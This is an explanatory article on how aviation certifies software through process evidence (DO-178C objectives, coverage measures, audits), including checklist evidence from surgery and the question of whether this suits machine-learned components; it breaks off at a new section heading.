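# Checklists and process assurance in aerospace, and whether they transfer to machine learning

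## Why does aviation judge software by how it was made?

Process assurance is confidence in a product based on evidence of how its makers developed and checked it, not only on tests of the finished product. Civil aviation relies on it for software. Before an airliner may carry passengers, an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify it, which means formally finding that it meets the safety rules that apply to it. For the software on board, much of the evidence is a record showing that the developer worked through a fixed list of checks, kept the results and opened them to audit. Engineers now want to install components whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as neural networks that spot other aircraft in a camera image. Whether the same kind of record can support those components depends on what it does for ordinary software. Aviation came to need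 such records for ordinary software because there is a limit to what testing can show.

### Two kinds of checklist

The checklist most people know is the card or screen a crew reads in the cockpit. People usually trace its origin to the crash of Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, at Wright Field in Ohio on 30 October 1935. The aircraft left the ground tail-low, pitched up, stalled at about 300 feet, hit the field and burned. The Army pilot, Major Ployer Hill, and Boeing's test pilot, Leslie Tower, died of their injuries.

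The accident board ruled out the structure, the engines and the automatic pilot as causes, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash*. A lock still held the elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose. With the elevator in that position, the aircraft would have behaved almost normally during the ground run, and the board thought it improbable that any pilot would notice the problem in time. The board did not determine why the lock was engaged. Nobody may have tried to release it, the pilot may have pressed the handle only part of the way, or the mechanism may have stuck. Samuel's *30 Oct 1935* quotes the co-pilot, Donald Putt, who survived and later recalled that neither he nor Hill had unlocked the controls. The familiar story that an expert crew forgot a step therefore relies more on Putt's memory than on the board's findings.

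The Air Corps nevertheless treated the accident as a problem of memory, and its staff wrote checklists for takeoff, flight, and before and after landing. These had earlier precedents. *The Checklist* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013) reports that an engineer at the Army's North Island school wrote detailed pre-flight inspection instructions around 1915, and that a British squadron commander produced something close to a modern checklist for the Bristol Fighter in 1918. The crash led to checklists becoming standard practice, but slowly. In 1937 the Royal Air Force still expected its pilots to memorize the drill.

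Engineering organisations work from a different sort of list, made up of objectives that the developer must show, with recorded evidence, to have been met. The main example is DO-178C, the current standard for airborne software. An item on a pilot's checklist names an act with a direct physical link to the hazard. For example, releasing the lock lets the elevator move, and the pilot can see it move. An objective concerns the work that produced the software, such as whether reviewers compared the design with its requirements. No objective specifies what the program should do when airspeed falls, and a completed list does not show that the program is free of faults. It therefore takes a further argument to conclude from a completed list that the aircraft is safe, whereas a pilot's checklist hardly needs one.

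### Hazards, severities and levels

How much of the engineering list applies depends on how much harm a fault could do. Developers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they consider what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or malfunctioned. They then place each "failure condition" in one of five severity classes. For large airliners, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) lists the classes and their permitted probabilities. This official guidance describes one acceptable "means of compliance" with the general safety rule for aircraft systems, which is a method the FAA accepts for showing that a developer has met the rule.

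The severity class also determines the development assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E that sets how many objectives apply and how strictly. Level A corresponds to potentially catastrophic effects and level E to no safety effect, according to the glossary of certification terms in the trade publication The Air Current. Levels B, C and D correspond to the three middle severity classes.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | DAL |
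|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
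| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | E |

A passenger entertainment system normally falls in the bottom row. An automatic landing system can reach the top one.

Each probability is an average over a whole fleet. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the condition to occur, over the lives of all aircraft of the type, by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A rate of 10⁻⁹ means one occurrence in a billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini put the chance of even one such failure at about 0.1 for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They did not think the target unreasonable, since an aircraft carries many critical systems.

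According to the FAA, the billion-hour figure came from a budget that British regulators drew up in connection with Concorde, the supersonic airliner, rather than from a measurement. The regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. Because analysing every hazard to add up the total was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

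The FAA allows no single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is, and does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the condition can happen. It also distinguishes failures from errors, and this distinction matters a great deal for software. A failure is an occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended, such as a pump seizing, while an error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation that may cause failures. Engineers can estimate how often pumps seize from records of other pumps, and can combine the rates of several pumps to get the rate for a system, but they have no comparable records for mistakes.

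So software has no failure rate of its own in these calculations. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the predecessor of the current guidance, explained that it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after development and testing. The FAA referred developers to an earlier edition of the software standard instead. A system whose failure would be catastrophic still has to meet the 10⁻⁹ target for its hardware failures, but its software has to meet the objectives for level A rather than a probability target.

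### What failure-free testing can prove

One might hope to fill the gap by running the software for long enough. The sum is short. Suppose that failures arrive at a constant average rate λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). If testers have in fact seen none, they can rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, every rate that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 and solving gives

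λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

as the upper bound on the rate. To bring that bound down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, T has to be about 3 billion hours, or some 342,000 years of continuous running without a failure. A thousand identical rigs would still need 342 years. For the major class the same rule asks for 300,000 hours, which 34 rigs could complete in a little over a year, so the difficulty belongs to the strict end of the table.

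Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They took a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure if the system only just met it. The wait would be about 1.1 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units. They added that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten units to be tested.

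Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence a failure-free test should give an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the program. If the program runs for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will survive a further t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, it has an even chance of surviving another thousand and about one chance in a thousand of surviving a million. For even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must first watch it run for a billion without failure. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants to be confident of a million must already have nearly all of that confidence before the test begins.

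Butler and Finelli found that speeding up the test helps only with systems that act rarely. If a system receives one input a month in service and testers can give it ten a second, testing it to their standard would take about 16 days. But flight controls already receive ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so testers can't speed up the tests much. Running many simulated copies in parallel looks more promising today, since a million copies would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. The bound would then hold only for the simulated world, because, as Littlewood and Strigini stressed, the test inputs have to be statistically representative of those in service. Someone also has to decide whether each output was correct.

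Developers can also fix each fault that testing finds, plot the falling failure rate and extend the curve. The returns diminish quickly, because the faults that cause failures most often are found first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli fitted such a curve to an experimental program and found that its developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

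Redundancy makes hardware much more reliable, but it is less effective for software. Three computers with separate power supplies seldom fail together, so an engineer can multiply their small failure probabilities to get the tiny probability that all three fail at once. The same calculation would work for three programs written by separate teams if their mistakes were unrelated. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for every team to handle. Measuring how often the versions fail together, at the low rates that matter, takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

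### Why evidence about the process came in

All of this would matter less if software wore out like a bearing, because engineers can use records of worn bearings to predict when the next one will fail. Butler and Finelli write that software does not physically fail. Its faults are present from the first hour of service until somebody removes them, and replacing the unit with a fresh copy brings back the same faults. Software only seems to fail at random because inputs arrive in no fixed order and occasionally one triggers a fault.

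A fault of this kind began as someone's mistake, such as a requirement that left out a case, a design that misread the requirement, or a slip in the code. This is a reason to examine the work as well as the result. If mistakes enter at known stages, checks at each stage can catch some of them, and a record that competent people carried out the checks is indirect evidence that fewer remain. The FAA calls this activity development assurance and defines it as the planned and systematic actions that substantiate, "to an adequate level of confidence", that developers have found and corrected errors. The FAA still accepts exhaustive testing and direct inspection for simple equipment, but it recognizes that complex or highly integrated systems have states that nobody can list in full, or too many states to test. A function with just two 32-bit inputs has about 18 billion billion input combinations,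 which would take some 585 years to test at a billion per second.

The phrase "adequate level of confidence" is not quantified, and nobody has derived 10⁻⁹ from a completed set of objectives. The evidence still includes testing, and much of the list consists of verification, which means checking that each development output meets its requirements.

Littlewood and Strigini pressed this objection early. They thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when engineers treat every other risk on the aircraft numerically, and they asked how much statistical evidence a good process could provide. Suppose a development method has produced n products and all n met their reliability goal. For an observer with no earlier opinion, the probability that the next product will also meet it is (n + 1) / (n + 2), so after ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve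 chance of missing the goal. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that somebody has established that the old ones succeeded, which for ultra-high reliability would itself take an immense amount of time in service. They concluded that claims based solely on the development method could be "only modest".

Their argument weakens any claim that a level A process delivers a known failure rate, but the FAA does not make that claim. It does not change the case for using process evidence, because the alternatives available in 1993 had the same problem. Butler and Finelli found neither relaxing the targets nor giving up on measuring them "very appealing", and ended by asking what should count as a credible method when no experiment can settle the matter. In practice, aviation relied on engineering judgement, organised into a list and backed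 by records.

### Trained and frozen networks

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour was set by training on data. The usual example is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results and passes the total on. In supervised learning, developers collect examples with the right answers attached, such as camera images in which people have labelled the aircraft, birds and drones. They start the network with more or less arbitrary parameters, feed it a batch of images and compute a single number, the error, for how far its outputs are from the labels. The training program uses calculus to find whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error, then nudges the parameter in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with batch after batch until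 the error stops falling usefully, and nobody writes a rule for telling a bird from a drone. The developers then test the network on labelled images they kept out of training, to estimate how well it generalises, meaning how well it performs on data from its intended domain that it was not trained on.

The developers can then stop training and permanently fix the parameters. In operation, this frozen model is ordinary software that performs a long, fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. On suitable hardware it is deterministic, so the same image always gives the same output, as The Air Current notes. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes such "learned" systems from "learning" ones, which continue to adapt in service, and the first certification efforts deal with frozen models. Freezing ensures that the component an authority approved does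 not change in flight. The remaining faults are like those in other software, in that they are present from the start and appear when a particular input triggers them, and the 3/T bound applies to them unchanged. But knowing that a network is deterministic does not let an engineer predict what it will do with an untried image, or explain why. According to the FAA, conventional assurance assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of the design, and the designer of a trained network cannot readily do that.

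## How does the software standard turn verification into a list of checks?

Designers of human-written software can explain every aspect of a design because they record where each part came from. They link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and other people review the links. DO-178C sets the objectives for this work. The American standards body RTCA published it in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the equivalent ED-12C a month later.

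In the United States, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as a means of compliance, "but not the only means". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), which requires an alternative to provide an equivalent level of software safety. The FAA expects developers who choose DO-178C to satisfy every objective that applies at their software's level.

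Three other standards cover the work around the software. ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, ARP4761A the safety assessments that determine the level, and DO-254 electronic hardware. System engineers write requirements for a whole system and then divide them between hardware and software, so the software team starts from requirements that other people wrote. DO-178C has objectives for showing that the software complies with those requirements, but establishing that the requirements are right falls under ARP4754B. A team can therefore meet every software objective and still deliver a program that does the wrong thing because the requirements were wrong.

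### Seventy-one objectives

DO-178C describes objectives, activities that would satisfy them, and the evidence that they have been satisfied. One objective is that the high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, comply with the system requirements. The usual activity is a review, and the evidence is a record of which versions the reviewer compared, what faults the reviewer found and how they were resolved. Developers may choose the order of their work. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) describes a company that developed level A flight control software in short repeated cycles instead of one long sequence.

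An annex to the standard lists the objectives in ten tables:

| Subject of the table | Objectives | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 7 | Five plans, plus standards for requirements, design and code |
| Development | 7 | Requirements, design description, source code, executable code, trace data |
| Checking the requirements | 7 | Review and analysis results |
| Checking the design | 13 | Review and analysis results |
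| Checking the code and its integration | 9 | Review and analysis results |
| Testing the executable code | 5 | Test cases, procedures and results |
| Checking the tests | 9 | Test reviews and coverage analyses |
| Configuration management | 6 | Configuration indexes, change records, problem reports |
| Quality assurance | 5 | Audit reports, completed checklists, non-compliance reports |
| Liaison with the authority | 3 | Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, Software Accomplishment Summary |

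The five tables on checking and testing contain 43 of the 71 objectives, and one of the five covers only whether the tests were good enough. The last row lists two documents. The developer uses the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification at the start of the project to tell the authority how it intends to meet the objectives, and the Software Accomplishment Summary at the end to report what it did.

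All 71 objectives apply at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. Level B omits the strictest measure of test coverage and a check on compiler-generated machine code that has no counterpart in the source code. Level C omits those two objectives, a weaker coverage measure, and six checks on whether the requirements, design and code suit the target computer or can be verified.

The largest drop is between levels C and D. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, went through the level D objectives one by one. None covers source code or low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. A level D developer still has to write high-level requirements and test the finished program against them, but can treat the program as a black box.

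The level also determines how many objectives need an independent checker, meaning someone other than the author of the item being checked. The number is 30 at level A, 18 at level B, five at level C and two at level D. The 30 at level A include all nine objectives for checking the tests. Level B still requires an independent checker for comparing high-level requirements with system requirements, and code with low-level requirements. At levels C and D, only quality assurance requires independence. Quality assurance staff audit whether everyone else followed the plans, rather than looking for errors in the program.

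This takes a lot of people. In the company that Umer studied, a project usually had 5 to 10 software developers and 12 to 20 specialists in configuration management, quality assurance, testing and liaison with the authority.

### A low-altitude alert, from requirement to test

A small invented function shows what the records look like. Suppose an aircraft needs an alert that sounds when it is low with its landing gear up, and a button that lets the crew test the alert. A real alert of this kind might well belong at a lower level, but level A brings in every objective. The developer gives each item a number and records which item above it justifies it:

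| Step | Item | Links up to |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | SYS-7: Alert the crew when the aircraft is below 500 feet with the landing gear up, and whenever they press the test button. | Aircraft function |
| High-level requirement | HLR-21: Turn the alert on within 0.5 seconds when height is below 500 feet and the gear is not locked down. | SYS-7 |
| High-level requirement | HLR-22: Turn the alert on while the crew hold the test button down, at any height. | SYS-7 |
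| Low-level requirement | LLR-63: Every 0.1 seconds, set `low` to true if height is below 500 feet, and otherwise to false. | HLR-21 |
| Low-level requirement | LLR-64: Set `gear_up` to false if the gear sensor reports "locked down", and otherwise to true. | HLR-21 |
| Low-level requirement | LLR-65: Set `alert` to `(low and gear_up) or test`. | HLR-21, HLR-22 |
| Source code | `alert := (low and gear_up) or test;` | LLR-65 |
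| Test case | TC-90: Height 400 feet, gear up, button released. Expect the alert within 0.5 seconds. | HLR-21 |

Some requirements don't link to any higher-level requirement. For example, height sensors occasionally give a false reading, so the designer might add a rule that the software ignores a low reading until three in a row agree. The system requirements don't include this rule. DO-178C calls it a derived requirement and allows it, but the developer has to report it to the system and safety engineers. The delay may matter a great deal to them, since waiting for two extra readings takes 0.2 of the 0.5 seconds allowed.

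Reviewers then work through each step with a checklist. Companies write their own from the objectives, so the wording varies. For the alert, the questions might be these:

- High-level requirements: Do HLR-21 and HLR-22 together cover everything in SYS-7? Do they contradict each other? Could a tester decide whether the software meets them? ("Within 0.5 seconds" passes and "promptly" does not.) Can the target computer respond that fast?
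- Low-level requirements: Do LLR-63 to LLR-65 deliver what HLR-21 and HLR-22 call for? Is the logic in LLR-65 right? What should happen at exactly 500 feet? Do the safety engineers know about the three-reading rule?
- Source code: Does each line do what its low-level requirement says and nothing more? Does it follow the coding standard? Can the program read `low` before anything has set it? Could the calculation finish late?
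- Tests: Does every requirement have at least one test? Do the tests include abnormal inputs, such as a dead height sensor? Did the expected results come from the requirements, and not from running the code? Has somebody explained every difference between expected and actual results?

A "yes" on the form is only as reliable as the reviewer who wrote it, but the form makes it harder to skip a question unnoticed. It also gives an auditor a name, a date and a version number to follow up.

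The links matter most when one is missing. Suppose the programmer copied the alert from an earlier aircraft, on which it stayed silent at high speed, and left these lines in:

`if speed > 250 then alert := false; end if;`

DO-178C requires traceability in both directions. Tracing down from requirements to code reveals requirements that nobody implemented, but it would miss this `if` statement, because every requirement under SYS-7 has its code and every test passes. Someone tracing up from the code would find that no requirement covers the statement. If the function is unwanted, the programmer deletes it. If somebody wants it, they must write a requirement, which then goes through the same reviews.

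### Measuring how much the tests exercised

A reviewer can miss a stray line in a long program, so from level C upwards developers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's code or logic the requirement-based tests have exercised. They do this in a fixed order, first confirming that every requirement has tests for normal and abnormal conditions, then running those tests while a tool records which parts of the code run.

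Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain why the first step is not enough in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. The requirements may leave out some of the program's behaviour, or describe it too coarsely for tests to reach all of it. Tests based on requirements also cannot show that the program does nothing beyond them. Two programmers can also implement the same requirement differently. One might turn on a "stop" indicator when the red light is on, while another turns it on when neither the green nor the yellow light is on. The person who wrote the tests may not know which version they are testing.

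DO-178C uses three increasingly strict measures of test coverage. The least strict, statement coverage, applies at levels A to C and requires the tests to run every statement at least once. One test is enough for the line that sets the alert. If the programmer had typed `or` instead of `and`, a test with the aircraft low and its gear up would still turn the alert on, and the test would pass despite the mistake.

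Decision coverage applies at levels A and B. A decision is an expression that is either true or false, and the tests must produce both results. For the alert, a second test with the aircraft high, its gear down and the button released would be enough. The mistyped `or` would again go undetected, because the alert stays off either way when all three inputs are false.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) applies only at level A. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. Write A for "low", B for "gear up" and C for "test button", so that the decision is "(A and B) or C". Four tests are enough:

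| Test | A: low | B: gear up | C: test button | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | On |
| FTF | False | True | False | Off |
| TFF | True | False | False | Off |
| TFT | True | False | True | On |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the alert changes between them, so A affects the alert. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT for C. The tests now catch the mistyped `or`, because it would make the alert come on at a safe height in FTF.

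Three conditions have eight possible combinations, so the four MC/DC tests are half the full set. The saving grows quickly with more inputs, because a decision with n inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC generally needs a minimum of n + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues include an exercise on an expression with 36 inputs. Testing every combination at 100 tests per second would take about 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

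Long expressions like that exist but are rare. The tutorial reports a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in five level A units from two aircraft models in 1995. Of these, 81% had a single condition, for which MC/DC adds nothing to decision coverage, and only two expressions had 36 or more conditions. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports an industry survey in which many developers thought the requirement difficult to meet and its cost exorbitant.

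The stray speed rule shows what the extra strictness can buy. Suppose that the programmer had built it into the main line instead of writing it separately:

`alert := ((low and gear_up) or test) and slow;`

Here `slow` is true at 250 knots or less. No requirement mentions speed, so the testers run all four tests at a normal approach speed, and `slow` is true every time. Statement coverage is complete, and so is decision coverage, since the alert has been both on and off. Only MC/DC is incomplete, because no test has shown that `slow` can change the result. At level B or C the coverage figures would be 100%, and a reviewer would have to notice the missing link to find the rule.

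Developers who find a gap like this have to work out its cause. They may have overlooked a test, left out a requirement or kept code that serves no purpose, or the code may be there deliberately for another configuration of the aircraft. Any test they add has to be written from a requirement rather than from the code. A test written from the code tends to treat whatever the code does as correct, and it cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement. For this reason Hayhurst and colleagues object to the phrase "MC/DC testing" and insist that coverage is a measure of testing, not a method.

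Full coverage does not show that the code is correct. Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes `low and (gear_up or test)`. All four tests in the table still give the expected results, and together they achieve full MC/DC of the faulty line. But the test button no longer works above 500 feet. Only two of the eight combinations reveal the mistake, those with the aircraft high and the button pressed, and the four tests include neither. A tester would find it by checking the words "at any height" in HLR-22 with a button press at 2,000 feet. Without those words in the requirement, there might be no such test, and the coverage figure would be the same.

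The machine code a computer runs also differs from the source code. A compiler can turn one source statement into several machine instructions with branches of their own. The software testing author Boris Beizer, whom the tutorial cites, estimated that tests covering every source statement in logic-heavy code might cover 75% or less of the resulting machine code. Developers may measure coverage on the source code, but at level A they must do additional verification if the compiler produces machine code they cannot trace to the source.

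### The four audits

The developer's own staff do nearly all of this checking. The authority's part is to find out whether they did it. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), an order to its certification engineers, described four reviews, which the industry knows as stage-of-involvement (SOI) audits:

- SOI 1, planning. This takes place once the company has finished and reviewed most of its plans and standards. Auditors judge whether people who followed the plans would meet every objective.
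- SOI 2, development. This takes place when at least half of the requirements, design and code are complete and reviewed. Auditors look at whether engineers are following the plans.
- SOI 3, verification. This takes place when at least half of the verification and test data are ready. Auditors examine the tests, their results and their coverage.
- SOI 4, final certification. This takes place after the final build, when verification is complete. Auditors check the finished software and its records against all the objectives.

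The middle two audits happen around the halfway mark, so the company can still change how it works. If auditors find at SOI 2 that reviewers have been approving vague requirements, the company can correct the remaining ones before anyone writes code from them.

Auditors cannot read everything, so they take samples. For the alert, an auditor might pick SYS-7 and ask to see every item that traces to it, down to the test results, then pick a line of code and trace it back up to the requirements. They could check whether the person who signed the review of LLR-65 also wrote that requirement, or ask a tester to rerun TC-90 while they watch. The FAA also expects the people who did the work to be available to answer questions, and interviews are harder to fake than forms filled in after the event.

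An auditor records a "finding" when the company fails to show compliance with one or more objectives. An "observation" is a suggestion for improving the process, and the company does not have to act on it before approval. If LLR-64 has no test, that is a finding, and the auditor must record which objective the company has not satisfied, what the company did and why that fell short. The company hears the findings at a closing briefing and can respond, often some days later. The review leader sends a written report within six weeks. Technical disputes that must be settled before certification go into a separate document called an issue paper.

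If an auditor samples 20 requirements and finds that two lack tests, others probably lack tests too. The company then has to look for the same fault in the remaining requirements and find out why its own checks didn't catch it. A clean sample is weaker evidence about the remaining requirements, because nobody outside the company has read most of the records.

The FAA's level of scrutiny also varied. Under the 2003 order, its engineers could score a project on 25 criteria, such as the developer's experience, the complexity of the software and the novelty of the design, for up to 212 points. A level A project scoring above 130 received medium involvement, which meant at least one visit. Level A projects scoring lower received high involvement, with two or more visits recommended. Level D projects typically had no visits. The order acknowledged that an engineer with too many demanding projects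 might not have the travel funds to visit them all.

The FAA can also delegate reviews to designees, private engineers it authorises to act on its behalf. The FAA noted that these engineers work "directly with or for the software developer". They know the project well but are less independent of it than a government auditor.

The official guidance has since become looser. In 2017 the FAA deleted part of the chapter on reviews "to allow flexibility", according to the notice of change in its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017). The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), which replaced that order, keep the reviews, sampling and use of designees but no longer name four stages. The four-stage pattern was written for DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, but companies still use the term SOI, and Umer describes SOI audits as a normal part of a DO-178C project.

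### Tools, problem reports and configuration control

Much of this work depends on other software. A program may generate the source code from a diagram, compile it, run the tests or measure their coverage. If a coverage tool wrongly reports 100%, the people relying on it will stop looking for untested code. DO-178C therefore requires developers to qualify any tool that replaces or automates a required step if nobody checks its output. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is reliable enough for its use. A companion standard, DO-330, has its own objectives for tool qualification.

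The rigour depends on what the tool could do to the aircraft's software. A code generator can put an error in, while a test tool can only fail to find one. The FAA sets out five tool qualification levels (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
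| Automates a check, and so also justifies dropping some other step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Automates a check and nothing more | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A generator that wrote the alert's code at level A, with nobody reviewing the result, would need TQL-1. A tool that only measured the coverage of that code would need TQL-5. Although a compiler produces the instructions that run on the aircraft, developers can often avoid qualifying it because they test those instructions afterwards.

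When a check finds something wrong, someone opens a problem report. Suppose a tester finds that the alert's test button does nothing at 2,000 feet. The report identifies the software version, describes what happened and stays open until someone has dealt with it. The programmer corrects the line by moving the brackets, and the developer carries out a change impact analysis to determine what else the correction could affect and which reviews and tests need repeating. Here a reviewer would compare the new line with LLR-65, and testers would rerun every test of the alert, add one at 2,000 feet and measure coverage again. Someone should also ask why the original code review missed the mistake.

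Problem reports also cover faults in the records and departures from the plans. An unsigned review needs a report even if the code has no faults. Developers may leave a report open at certification if they can justify it, but they must list it in the Software Accomplishment Summary. An open report can count against a company later, because the FAA lets companies use processes based on DO-178B for new software only if no audit or open report has revealed a weakness that leaves an objective unmet.

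These records are useful only if engineers can tell which version of the software they describe. Configuration management keeps track of this. The developer gives every requirement, source file, test and document an identifier and a version, stores approved sets of them as baselines, and allows changes only through a recorded procedure. One index lists everything that makes up the software, and another lists the compilers, computers and settings used to build and test it. Engineers should be able to use the two indexes to rebuild the same program years later.

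Before official tests on the aircraft, inspectors check that the program on board matches the records. Under the FAA's 2018 order, they verify that the files came from the controlled library and that staff followed the approved instructions to build and load them. They also compare the part and version numbers in the equipment with those in the records. This comparison should reveal whether the equipment still has the old version of the alert, with its brackets in the wrong place.

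## What evidence is there that checklists and process controls prevent failures?

Teams review, test and audit their work on the assumption that these checks reduce failures. This is hard to verify for airliner software, because dangerous failures are so rare that even a large fleet produces few. It is easier to verify in surgery, because hospitals perform hundreds of millions of operations a year, and enough patients die afterwards for researchers to compare death rates before and after a checklist is introduced.

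### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Staff check the patient's identity and the site of the operation, introduce themselves by name and role, confirm that any antibiotics were given within the past hour, and count the sponges. The list resembles a pilot's checklist more than DO-178C, since most items are actions that guard directly against a particular harm.

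In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed one group of patients, introduced the checklist over one week to one month, and then followed a second group.

A much larger test came when the health ministry in Ontario, Canada, required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months of operations before each of 101 hospitals adopted a list with three months afterwards. The two studies produced very different results:

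| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% fell to 0.8% | 0.71% fell to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% fell to 7.0% | 3.86% fell to 3.82% |
| Patients treated without an overnight stay | About 10% | About 61% |
| Preparation of staff | Local lead investigator, training materials, visits from the researchers | Left to each hospital, with no required team training |

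The eight-hospital result is based on few deaths, roughly 56 before the checklist and 32 after. The study also had no control group and compared each hospital only with its own recent past, so the measured effect includes anything else that improved in those months, such as any extra care that staff took because they knew about the study. At the four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Haynes and colleagues also tracked six basic safety steps. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, but more than four in ten still missed at least one.

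The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect of that size. Its 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a fall of 20% to a rise of 3%, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a halving. Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent because most of their patients had minor procedures, but that can't fully explain the result. The death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58% among patients who stayed overnight, and from 4.51% to 4.12% among emergency patients. Neither change was statistically significant.

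Another explanation is that Ontario's staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Almost all of the large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations, but the hospitals supplied these figures themselves. Urbach and colleagues describe a hospital in the Netherlands where staff completed the checklist in full for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Patients with a fully completed checklist had far lower odds of death than patients before the checklist was introduced, while those with a partly completed one did no better. Staff are more likely to finish a checklist when an operation is going well and to abandon it when a patient is bleeding to death, and Urbach and colleagues thought that this selection probably explained much of the pattern.

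They also noted that, apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies showing large benefits had either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a longer set of checklists covering the whole hospital stay. In the *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, Berry, Edmondson and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the uneven results. They based a twelve-part programme for South Carolina hospitals on the view that a checklist works only if surgical teams change how they behave.

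Training doesn't guarantee better outcomes either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American programme with team training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but overall deaths went from 0.9% to 1.0%. Most of the research also has the same weakness as the original study. The 13 studies in a later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, are before-and-after comparisons, cohort studies and one longitudinal study, all with convenience samples.

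Surgical checklists probably prevent some deaths where teams use them seriously. But in Ontario, near-perfect recorded compliance came with almost no measurable change in outcomes, which is worrying for anyone who relies on records of completed checks. Aviation has some protection against this problem, because an auditor who samples reviews, interviews the reviewers and asks to see a test rerun is more likely to notice box-ticking than a ministry that collects compliance percentages.

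### The service record of airliner software

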